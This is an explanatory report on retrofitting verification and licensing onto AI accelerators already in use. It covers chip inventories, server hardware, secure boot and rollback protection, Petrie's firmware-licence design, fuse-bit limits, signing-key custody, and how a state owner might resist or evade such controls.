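# Retrofitting verification and licensing onto AI accelerators already in use

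## The installed chips and what a retrofit must withstand

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Huawei Ascend chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers of the largest models run thousands of them together for weeks or months. Accelerators are a natural subject for an international agreement on AI because they are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and nobody can train a frontier model without them. Governments could agree on which uses of the chips to allow, and each would then want to check that the others comply. But the chips already in data centres were not designed for this. They have no way to prove to a rival government what work they have done, and they do not stop when a permission expires.

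A retrofit adds verification or licensing to a chip already in use by changing the software, the firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip itself) or the hardware around the chip. Proposals range from an update that looks routine to a sealed enclosure around a whole rack. With any method, one party, the prover, has to show that it complies, and another, the verifier, checks. The difficult case is when the prover is a state that owns the machines, controls the building and employs everyone who works there.

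### How many chips there are, and who owns them

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts and press reports. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used the institute's data to examine how many of these chips an inspectorate could find. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million had a known owning company, 1.12 million went to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million went to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the chips to the facilities that house them.

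The total is well above 20 million by now. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, puts Broadcom's deliveries of Google's TPU accelerators at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months. The counts are also imprecise. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, the database does not subtract retired chips, and it covers Nvidia only from 2022 and most other designers only from 2024. If the figure for China is similarly uncertain, an inspector who checked a Chinese declaration against it could miss several hundred thousand chips.

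Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit equal to the rated output of one Nvidia H100. Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to around 8 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a separate estimate, calculated from customs records, that about 10 percent of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that "Chinese" in the ownership data refers to companies based in China, not the government, though a government that signs a treaty can command those companies.

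Epoch AI estimates that China now gets more of its AI computing power, measured by rated speed, from Huawei than from Nvidia. Any retrofit that needs the chip maker's cooperation therefore needs Huawei's for a large part of the chips in China, and Huawei is subject to the government that the verifier wants to check.

### Why new chips will not solve the problem soon

An agreement could require verification features in every new accelerator and let the old ones fall out of use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips is easier than tracking existing ones, because one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and three companies make the specialised memory. Chips already sold are past that bottleneck, so they enter a control regime only if their owner declares them or somebody finds them.

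How long the wait would be is the subject of a rough sum by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of add-on devices that would let an accelerator's owner prove how it uses the chip. The clock starts when manufacturers begin serious work:

(1 to 4 years to change all leading designs) + (2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

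The first term is close to a guess, since Nvidia does not publish its design timelines. The second is based on how long chips stay in use at the frontier. Its low and high ends match the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, which was 2.7 years across all the designs Epoch AI examined and 3.9 years for designs from Nvidia's V100 onward. Individual designs in the later group ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years, so the true spread is a little wider than the sum implies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a slower timeline from earlier work for metering built into the chip, with 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

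"Displaced" here means no longer useful for training the most advanced models, though the chips still run. If the world's stock of computing power kept doubling every nine months, chips from before the changeover would make up about 8 percent of it after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9. That small share would still include every accelerator now in service, and developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. An agreement that capped chip production would also stop the share from shrinking. Petrie and Aarne note that their estimate lengthens if growth slows, and slower growth may be what the parties want.

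Retrofits could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or an added component could be ready in two to four years if integration is straightforward, which they say it may not be. They say such devices should be ready by 2027, in time for the data centres being built in the second half of the decade. In April 2026 Ansari still classed the devices as needing research and development.

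### Inside one machine

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, is a convenient example. Petrie and Aarne describe its layout, and most other AI servers have the same parts in a different arrangement.

The accelerator die sits at the centre and does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the state of the job, including the weights of the model under training. The die also carries small general-purpose processors that manage the chip. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 of these cores, and some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host computer and has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Firmware retrofits attach here because they can observe more than they could from any other position, and because an attacker has trouble interfering with signals that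 never leave the die.

The host CPU, one step out, is an ordinary server processor. It runs the operating system and the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the accelerator. In the NVL72, one CPU serves two accelerators. Programs that report a machine's location or record its workload would run on this CPU.

The tray that holds these parts also has a management controller, a small separate computer, on its own network, that operators use to monitor the hardware. In newer servers the controller is a plug-in module, so an owner could swap it for one that also reports to a verifier. The controller already has power readings, but it sits off the main data path, which makes it easier for an owner to feed it false data. Each tray also has eight slots for storage drives, and a monitoring device in a spare slot could in principle read the accelerator's memory directly. However,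 its readings would pass through several components the owner controls, and Nvidia's current confidential-computing mode blocks such access entirely.

Two fast networks connect the tray's accelerators to others. The scale-up network, which Nvidia calls NVLink, runs through nine switches in the rack and joins all 72 accelerators closely enough that they can work almost as one. The scale-out network is slower and joins racks to each other. In this design, each accelerator has its own network interface controller (NIC), which connects it to the data centre's switches over optical cable. The NIC has access to all traffic between its accelerator and other racks, and it can encrypt that traffic and read the accelerator's memory. Operators can also replace it with another company's product, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 systems. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne regard the NIC as a strong candidate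 for a retrofit.

| Part of the machine | Retrofit that attaches there | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Management processors on the accelerator | Firmware that checks for a licence | The accelerator's maker, to sign the code; the owner, to install it |
| Host CPU and driver | Location reports; signed workload records | The makers whose hardware keys sign the reports; the owner |
| Management controller or spare slot | Add-on monitor of power or memory | A third party could build it; the owner installs it |
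| NIC | Replacement card that records, encrypts or restricts traffic | The NIC's maker or a rival supplier; the owner |
| Links and switches | Bandwidth limits; network taps that copy traffic | The switch maker for limits in its firmware; third parties for taps |
| Power feeds | Power sensors | Third parties; the owner |
| Tray, rack or room | Sealed enclosure, cameras | The owner, who must admit installers and inspectors |

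The owner appears in every row of the table because a retrofit can reach a machine only if whoever holds it lets the installer in or runs the update. When the owner is a state, that consent is a political decision, and the state can reverse it.

### Signed code and protected processors

Anyone who administers a server can replace its ordinary software, including the driver, but on most modern accelerators only the manufacturer can produce firmware that the chip will run. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key. At start-up, a check called secure boot verifies the signature using data held on the chip, and firmware that fails the check does not load.

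Secure boot alone would let an owner who disliked a new licensing rule reinstall the firmware from before it, because the older version also carries a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a version number in secure memory. The number can only increase, and the chip rejects any firmware with a lower one. Together, the two protections keep an owner from undoing a firmware retrofit after installing it, so whether a given accelerator model has both is one of the first facts a negotiator would need.

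Neither is secure against someone with physical access to the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack is to load altered firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage at the instant it checks the signature. On a chip without defences against this "glitching", the check can wrongly pass. Designers have countermeasures, such as repeating the check several times and comparing the results, but nobody can add circuitry to a chip already in service.

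Attestation also uses the same keys. The device reports what hardware it is and what software it has loaded, and signs the report with a key that never leaves the hardware. Ansari describes attestation on Nvidia's H100, where Nvidia fuses the keys into the chip. A verifier who trusts Nvidia can then tell a genuine H100 with approved firmware from an imitation. The report covers only that device and the software on it, not other machines in the facility.

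A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's operator. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that data centre staff cannot read their data. With attestation added, a model's owner could show that a particular program ran inside the protected area without revealing the model. But TEEs are designed to resist attackers who work mostly through software, and Nvidia does not claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

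### Showing what was done and stopping what is not allowed

Verification produces evidence about work the chips have done, while licensing makes a chip slow down or stop if it lacks a current permission. A retrofit may do one well and the other not at all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between verifying claims, which a chip's owner may do voluntarily, and enforcing rules, which several governments might control jointly.

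Workload records from a TEE make it hard to forge the history of a training run, but they don't prevent the owner from running other software that keeps no records. A chip that works only with a valid licence may give the verifier no information about what it computed during the licence period. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining records and licensing, so that an authority renews a licence only after auditors have received evidence about the previous period.

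Ansari provides the most systematic survey of how ready these mechanisms are, sorting 20 by function (7 for monitoring, 6 for verification, 7 for enforcement) and rating each on a four-step scale. The entries relevant to installed chips are as follows.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring; cloud providers' billing records |
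| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Attestation with commercial TEEs; location tracking in software; outside limits on cluster size |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | Attestation that resists a state; cryptographic proof of training; monitoring processors in secure enclosures; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Concept only | Network limits inside the chip; training runs that need several governments' signatures |

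Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals needs most are the least mature. The ratings come from a literature review, not from tests, and they mostly measure whether somebody could build a mechanism, not whether it would hold against the owner. For instance, Ansari rates limits on cluster size as near-term, though a state with its own technicians and cable could try to rewire the cluster. Ansari also did not sort the mechanisms by whether they suit chips already in use. Some, such as off-switches scattered across the die, need new chips.

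### The owner as adversary

A retrofit must withstand attacks by the chips' owner, whereas most commercial security assumes that the owner is on the defender's side. A state owner can keep the machines for as long as it likes, unguarded unless the agreement provides for a guard, and can buy or build the instruments of a chip failure-analysis laboratory. It also has thousands of identical units, so its engineers can destroy a few hundred while developing an attack and then use it on the rest. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert state effort to involve perhaps hundreds of specialists. They add that a state could plant weaknesses in the verification equipment if it helps to design it, which it might insist on doing before it trusts the equipment.

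Such an owner may behave in three ways, depending on its aims, and each calls for a different defence. The first is to refuse installation, by keeping inspectors out or declining the update. No technology can prevent this, but the refusal is visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement can define non-cooperation as itself a violation and treat it as a sign of something worse.

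It may instead accept the retrofit and cheat covertly by tampering with some machines, reporting a few as lost, or never declaring a site at all. A retrofit does nothing about undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but warn that detection might fail below that. The need for secrecy limits how many people can know about the cheating and how many machines they can tamper with before an inspector notices.

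The last possibility is open withdrawal, in which the state announces that it has quit, expels the inspectors and keeps the hardware. It no longer needs to act in secret. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts searching for a flaw, followed by a systematic process for stripping the controls from many machines. Evidence of past behaviour does not restrain such a state. A retrofit then helps only if it keeps the chips from working, or at least delays their return to use.

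In both covert cheating and withdrawal, the number of chips that an attack can free matters more than whether the attack is possible. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of accelerators for several months, the scale of frontier development. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days. A single freed H800 would need about 314 years to do the same work. A laboratory technique that takes a skilled team a week per chip is therefore no great threat to the agreement, but a firmware flaw that a technician can exploit with a USB stick could end the agreement in a month.

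The exception depends on what a single broken chip gives away. If engineers extract a key that works on other chips, or learn from one chip how to break others without a laboratory, the difficulty of the first break hardly matters. Even a key unique to one chip lets its holder sign false reports in that chip's name. An attacker who wants to steal secrets, such as another party's model weights, may need to compromise only one device. A sound design therefore gives every device its own key and stores nothing on any device that would unlock the others.

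Researchers disagree somewhat about how well physical attacks scale. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for nation states. This is convincing for the methods Ansari has in mind, such as rewiring a circuit with a focused ion beam, but less so for voltage glitching, which may require only a cheap circuit board once somebody has found the right timing. Petrie and Aarne leave the question open and say that settling it would require knowing how often a modification succeeds, how much equipment exists, and how much time and money each chip takes. Nobody has published those figures for a determined state attacking a current data-centre accelerator.

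### Evidence of tampering as the standard

If no retrofit can permanently keep a state out of its own machines, a negotiator needs another standard for what is good enough. Ansari proposes the one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. The agency's seals and cameras deter diversion by making it likely to leave traces that inspectors later find, though they do not make theft impossible. Under that standard, a signatory that attacked its own accelerators could not count on hiding it. Petrie and Aarne reach the same view for verification, for which they consider a tamper-evident enclosure (one that shows afterwards that somebody opened it) sufficient. They concede that skilled attackers have apparently defeated some older seals, but say that doing so undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be much harder.

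This makes the technical requirement much easier to meet, and the requirement seems right for covert cheating. But it relies more on people. Inspectors must check the machines often enough to catch a violation before the violator benefits, and governments must act on ambiguous findings. Hardware faults will produce many such findings, because they give owners innocent reasons to open machines frequently. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware issues accounted for 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions.

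The nuclear model also doesn't help once a state stops caring whether it is caught. For commitments about future use, Petrie and Aarne ask for tamper response, meaning an enclosure that detects an intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the controls. That is much harder to add to a machine already in service, and a government has good reason to hesitate before letting a rival's engineers install a self-destruct mechanism in its data centres.

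## Licensing chips through a firmware update

Offline licensing makes an accelerator stop computing unless it holds a current license, a small signed file that the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version simple enough to deliver to chips already sold. It was designed for American export controls, so the expected opponent was a smuggler or a company. A government that owns the chips is a harder opponent.

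The design adds no hardware. If a chip already has the right security features, Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows several years for licensing and similar controls, partly because it assumes they will include strong protection against physical tampering, which Petrie leaves for later generations of chips.

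### What the licence contains

Each licence permits one chip to do a fixed amount of work. It has four parts:

| Field | What it contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | The identity of one particular chip | Using one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence ID | A number that rises with each new licence | Using the same licence twice |
| Allowance | The number of clock cycles the chip may run | Unlimited use |
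| Signature | The regulator's cryptographic signature over the other fields | Forged or edited licences |

When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the chip's maker signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a licence in local memory and checks it. The licence's device ID must match the chip's, its licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used, and its allowance must be a sensible number (not negative, for instance). Its signature must match the regulator's public key. Petrie puts that key inside the firmware file, so if an owner replaced it, the maker's signature would become invalid and the firmware would not load.

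If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does not compute. If all four pass, the chip records the licence ID in protected memory, adds the allowance to a usage meter and works normally. The meter counts down as the clock runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and because they track running time, which is easy to write rules about. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other quantities that firmware could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory or to other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, which is closer to how researchers measure the size of a training run. A cycle count is cruder because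 it comes out the same whether the chip is training a weapons model or answering customers' questions, so a licence in cycles can only turn a chip on or off.

Petrie's design halts an unlicensed chip, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip might instead keep running at reduced speed, or lose only one capability, such as fast memory transfers. They also point to a similar commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of processors they already own. Intel's customers, however, have little reason to spend as much on bypassing the licence as a national laboratory could.

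### How long a chip runs after the regulator stops renewing

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. For a chip running at about 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, the calculation is:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Nvidia lists a base clock of 1,125 MHz and a boost clock of 1,755 MHz for the PCIe version of its H100, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot. The same licence would last 10.3 days at the base clock and 6.6 days at the boost clock. Slowing the chip down makes the licence last longer but doesn't give the owner more computing.

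A regulator who wanted a fast cut-off would issue short licences. The obstacle is the memory in which the chip records the ones it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an earlier copy and make a spent licence look new. Petrie suggests the one-way fuses that many chips already use for rollback protection, which the chip can set but nobody can reset. There may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Each new record must set at least one more bit, so 100 bits can record at most 100 licences, however cleverly an engineer encodes them. If the chip must last five years:

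(5 × 365 days) ÷ 100 licences ≈ 18 days per licence

Each licence would then need to allow about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 GHz, so a chip that had just loaded one would keep running for 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing more. If renewal dates were spread evenly, chips would stop after nine days on average. Petrie would also like chips to hold several licences at once to avoid needless interruptions, but each spare licence would let a chip run for another 18 days.

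About 6,300 H800s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in 18 days if the job divided perfectly among them. A state that expected to be cut off could time a run of that size to finish before its licences expired. Licences of 6.8 days would leave less time for training, but they would need about 270 fuse bits over five years, and daily licences would need more than 1,800.

Restarts make the shortage worse. In this design, a chip loses any unspent allowance when it powers off and needs a new licence, which uses another bit, to start again. With 100 bits, it can start at most 100 times. A chip that needed a restart every two weeks would use up its bits in under four years, whatever the regulator allowed.

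### Requesting a fresh authorisation at each start

Petrie offers an alternative for chips with no spare protected memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request that contains a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs and returns it. The chip accepts only a reply to its current request, so old authorisations don't work and the chip doesn't need to record which ones it has used.

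*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this method in a design for new chips and estimates the risk of a repeated random number. With 128-bit numbers and 36 trillion earlier licences, a new request has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching an old one. This assumes that the numbers are random, and the paper warns that the quality of a random number generator is difficult to verify.

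Without the fuse limit, a regulator could shorten the licence period to a day. Signing a daily licence for each of a million chips would take about 12 signatures per second, which is easily manageable. Delivering the licences is harder, because a chip that restarts can do nothing until the regulator replies. A broken connection or a slow official could therefore leave a data centre idle. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends licences that last days, to allow time for repairs, and emergency delivery by satellite link or by carrying a storage device to the site.

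A state owner would also object that the regulator could now take machines out of service at a day's notice. The fuse-based design gives the owner a buffer of perhaps 18 days in a dispute, and a government might refuse to join without it. The parties would have to negotiate the length of a licence, much as they would negotiate the notice period for withdrawal.

### Which chips could accept the update

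Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: signed firmware with rollback protection, and protected memory for the device ID and used licences. Requesting a fresh authorisation at each start can replace the licence records. Petrie rates attestation, duplicate meters and tamper protection as medium priorities.

The basic features are common in data centre hardware. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share hardware designs, requires components to hold a trusted public key, check firmware against it, and be able to revoke firmware the maker signed earlier. *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation* (Gupta, 2025) describes rollback protection that stores its version number in fuses.

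For the H100, Petrie relies on an Nvidia product brief. In it, Nvidia says that a security chip called the CEC checks the firmware before the GPU can start, and lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" among its functions. Rollback protection implies protected memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has everything the design needs. Nvidia also says that it burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100, so a regulator could tell the chips apart. This is good evidence that the features exist, but it comes from the manufacturer's documents rather than from an attempt to run licensing firmware on the chip. Petrie could not find out how many spare fuse bits the H100 has, and whether its licences would last a week or several months depends on that number.

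Older Nvidia chips vary in their security features, sometimes within a single model. During a shortage of CEC chips, Nvidia began selling some boards without them. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these boards keep secure boot and rollback protection but cannot attest to their firmware or revoke keys. Lenovo Press confirms this for the A100 and adds that owners may mix the two kinds when they upgrade a server. An inspector would therefore need part numbers, not just model names, to tell which A100s can attest to their firmware.

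| Accelerator | What its maker has disclosed | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Signed firmware, rollback protection, key revocation, a unique key in fuses | Number of spare fuse bits |
| Nvidia A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2 without the CEC | Signed firmware, rollback protection | No firmware attestation or key revocation |
| Nvidia V100 | Authenticated firmware | Nvidia dates firmware revocation to later generations |
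| AMD MI300X | Regular firmware updates; a component labelled "ROT", probably for "root of trust" | Rollback protection |
| Huawei Ascend | Confidential computing, at least as a plan | Rollback protection on installed chips; spare protected memory |

AMD (2026) lists 14 firmware releases for the MI300X between July 2024 and May 2026, so a working channel for delivering updates exists. The release notes don't mention rollback protection, but this is weak evidence that the chip lacks it, because release notes are a poor guide to security features. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, the designer of Ascend, among the companies that have implemented or announced confidential computing, which relies on secure boot. Huawei also describes secure boot on its Kunpeng host processors, where the chain of checks starts from Huawei's own root key. If Ascend works the same way, as seems likely, only Huawei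 could sign licensing firmware for it.

### Old firmware and spent licences

The update must advance the chip's rollback counter, or the owner could go back to the earlier firmware. Petrie wants the regulator to confirm that the counter has advanced, ideally through attestation. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia already does not support downgrades from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its confidential-computing features. An unsupported downgrade may still be possible, so a regulator would need the counter to rule it out.

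The counter blocks only versions older than the one it records. If the maker later signs a release with a flaw in the licence check, any chip with a lower counter can install that release and stay on it. The maker can publish a correction and ask owners to advance their counters, but an owner who wants to avoid licensing will decline. Withholding licences won't make that owner update either, because the flawed firmware may run without them. One flawed release could therefore end licensing for every chip whose owner kept a copy.

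The industry's record makes such a release likely enough to plan for. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, and several cases in which individuals on small budgets defeated large companies' hardware security. But they also note that recent iPhones have resisted publicly known attack methods far better than early ones did. Flaws are also getting easier to find. *Mjolnir* (2026) uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in Caliptra and OpenTitan, two openly published designs for the part of a chip that carries out secure boot. The maker can use such agents before a release, but an owner who uses them afterward needs to find only one serious flaw that the maker missed.

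The first code a chip runs at start-up is stored in read-only memory, which no update can change, so a flaw there would mean replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Reused licences are less of a problem because the rising licence ID and the one-way record already guard against them. An owner might instead save unused licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence from the chip that it has spent earlier licences before the regulator grants more. The regulator can also limit how many licences it issues in advance, which caps the stock without any reporting from the chip.

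### The meter and the halt

An owner might also interfere with the signals that the meter counts, so that the chip does more work than it records. Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them, a defence that comes from earlier work by Kulp and colleagues. Accelerators probably have more than one hardware clock, and the clocks' counts should agree. If they don't, the chip discards the rest of its allowance.

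The penalty is necessary because an owner could otherwise keep trying until an attempt succeeded. With it, though, an innocent owner could lose up to 18 days of permitted use and one of a limited number of fuse bits because of an ordinary fault. Someone would have to test how often healthy chips produce inconsistent readings before a government could accept this on hundreds of thousands of machines.

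The firmware must also compare the meter with the allowance often enough, and the halt must work when triggered. Petrie recommends tying the comparison to an essential operation that the chip performs constantly. This is the least specified part of the design, and how well it would work depends on internal details of each accelerator that only its designer knows.

Physical attacks on secure boot can defeat the scheme, and a state with its own laboratories is better equipped than a smuggler to attempt them. Petrie argued that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, and recommended unannounced inspections to look for signs of them. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie concedes that firmware licensing has single points of failure and proposes building thousands of separate locks into each new chip. That design would not protect chips already in use.

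### Two keys that nobody may lose

The scheme depends on two private keys in different hands. The regulator's key signs licences, and the chip maker's key signs firmware.

Anyone who obtained the regulator's key could write unlimited licences for any chip that trusts it. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by some fraction of them, such as two thirds, so that stealing one key is not enough. The off-switch paper adds that regulators could keep their keys in specialised security hardware and use different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from any one theft. If the regulator's key is stored in firmware rather than wired into the chip, the maker can also issue an update that replaces it. But the owner must install the update, and a state that had stolen the old key would not want to.

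The maker's key is even more valuable, since its holder could sign firmware that has no licence check. A thief could copy the key. Petrie also considers the possibility of an intelligence service recruiting an employee to slip a weakness into an official release. That release would carry a genuine signature, so the chip's signature check would not detect the weakness.

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and leaked stolen data, including two expired code-signing certificates that other criminals then used to make malware look legitimate. The certificates were for signing Windows software, not the code that a GPU checks at start-up, so the theft did not unlock any accelerators. An intelligence service whose country wanted the firmware key would have far greater resources than Lapsus$.

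Losing a key altogether would be equally serious. If somebody destroyed every copy of the regulator's key, no chip could renew its licence, and all of them would stop within one licence period. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen and used to free the chips from the regulator's control, so the parties would have to weigh that risk against the risk of losing every copy.

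### Drivers and the cryptocurrency limit

The licence check could also go in the driver, where it would be easier to write and quicker to distribute. But the driver runs on the owner's computer, so the owner can replace it, and the accelerator cannot reliably reject the replacement. A limit in the driver would restrain customers who want to follow the rules or lack the skill to evade them, but not a state, which would have both the motive and the skill to bypass it.

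Nvidia tried a similar limit in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards before gamers could. In February it announced that the driver for the GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said that the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to keep owners from removing the limit. In March, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of the driver without the limit. It withdrew the file but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

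Nvidia extended a revised limit to more cards that May. A year later NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced that its program had restored full speed. The limit had held that long against hobbyists and small businesses who only wanted a better return on their graphics cards. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the reason for both the limit and the efforts to bypass it.

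Petrie argues that licensing is probably simpler to build than the mining limit, because the firmware does not have to recognise a type of work. Miners could try to disguise their calculations as another type of work, but a chip with no licence would refuse all work. The driver that the manufacturer released by mistake through its normal channel is a more worrying precedent, because a licensing scheme would depend on the same company never making a similar mistake in its firmware.

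### Checking the work as well as the time

A licence measured in clock cycles applies equally to all work, but an agreement may permit some uses of the chips and forbid others. Petrie and Aarne propose using the small management processors already on many accelerators to run more detailed checks. With new firmware, these processors could count arithmetic operations, examine the programs sent to the chip, or take snapshots of its memory to compare with the owner's declared workload.

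Several of the quantities that O'Gara and colleagues list would be useful for licensing. Heavy traffic between accelerators, for example, suggests training across many chips, and the volume of data moving to the host computer can show how often a training run saves its progress. A licence might then allow unlimited arithmetic but little traffic between chips, which would allow much ordinary use but make a large training run very slow.

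A more detailed rule gives the owner more room to disguise the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that a state could make training look like inference (running a finished model) by accepting a speed loss of perhaps 20 percent. Its alternatives are to approve each workload separately or to renew a licence only if memory snapshots match a declared record. Both give the regulator much more to examine than a cycle count would.

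Processing speed is another constraint. Petrie and Aarne would like the checking processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, to verify samples of the results. The existing management processors were built to manage the chip and are unlikely to be nearly that fast. They could count and record, but most of the recalculation would have to happen elsewhere.

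Such firmware is difficult to audit. Nvidia added encrypted firmware to its GPUs between the Turing and Ampere generations, so an auditor may be unable to read an update without Nvidia's help. Even with the source code, the auditor would have to confirm that the firmware running on the chips was built from it. Baker and colleagues observe that Nvidia's GPUs use a general-purpose management processor, where security specialists would prefer a small, separate one dedicated to security. A general-purpose processor runs more code, and a weakness in any of it may affect the licence check.

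Licensing firmware runs on hardware that neither the verifier nor the owner can fully inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary has not altered a chip during design or manufacture. A firmware update cannot repair such alterations. The verifier fears a hidden way around the licence, while the owner fears that the update will send out secrets or shut down the machines in a crisis. Both would need to examine the same code, which the manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep private.

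### What a state owner would have to accept

Installing the firmware is quick. Owners of Nvidia's DGX H100 and H200 servers download firmware packages from a support portal, according to Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* release notes. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists an update time of about 12 minutes for the tray that holds a server's eight GPUs. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 such trays, and an operator who updated 500 at a time would need about five hours, not counting the time to stop and restart workloads.

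The chip's owner has to choose to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it by law, or make it a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. These measures suit a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but they would have little effect on a government already shut out by export controls or on a holder of smuggled chips. Keeping old firmware has drawbacks, since some features need newer versions, but a state that values its independence can do without those features. To accept the update, a state would have to get something it wants in return, such as the same restriction on its rival.

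That bargain is weaker where a government can give orders to the chip maker. Suppose China and the United States agreed to license each other's accelerators. The Chinese government would not control Nvidia's signing key, so the scheme would work roughly as Petrie intended on Nvidia chips in China. But the US government might order Nvidia to sign a new release without the licence check for chips in America, and the rollback counter would accept it because its version number would be higher. Huawei could do the same for Beijing on Ascend chips. Firmware licensing would therefore give China little assurance about the chips held by American companies, which account for most of the world's AI computing power. It would give the United States no assurance about the Ascends that make up a growing share of China's smaller stock.

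As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking the old key might transfer the authority to approve firmware from the maker to the verifier. This looks impossible on Ampere boards without the CEC, which cannot revoke keys. On other hardware, a state would have to let its rival control the lowest layer of code on its most valuable computers. That is a larger concession than the licence itself, and it leads to wider disputes over who controls updates.

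They also describe a milder licensing arrangement, in which a small, known group of the owner's own chips would approve all licence requests while the verifier watched the traffic to and from them. The verifier would learn how many chips were in use but could not switch any off, which removes the fear of a foreign shutdown but also the power to stop a violation. The arrangement might suit two governments that want warning of each other's activities more than control over them, though it still requires that neither maker's government has secretly replaced the firmware.

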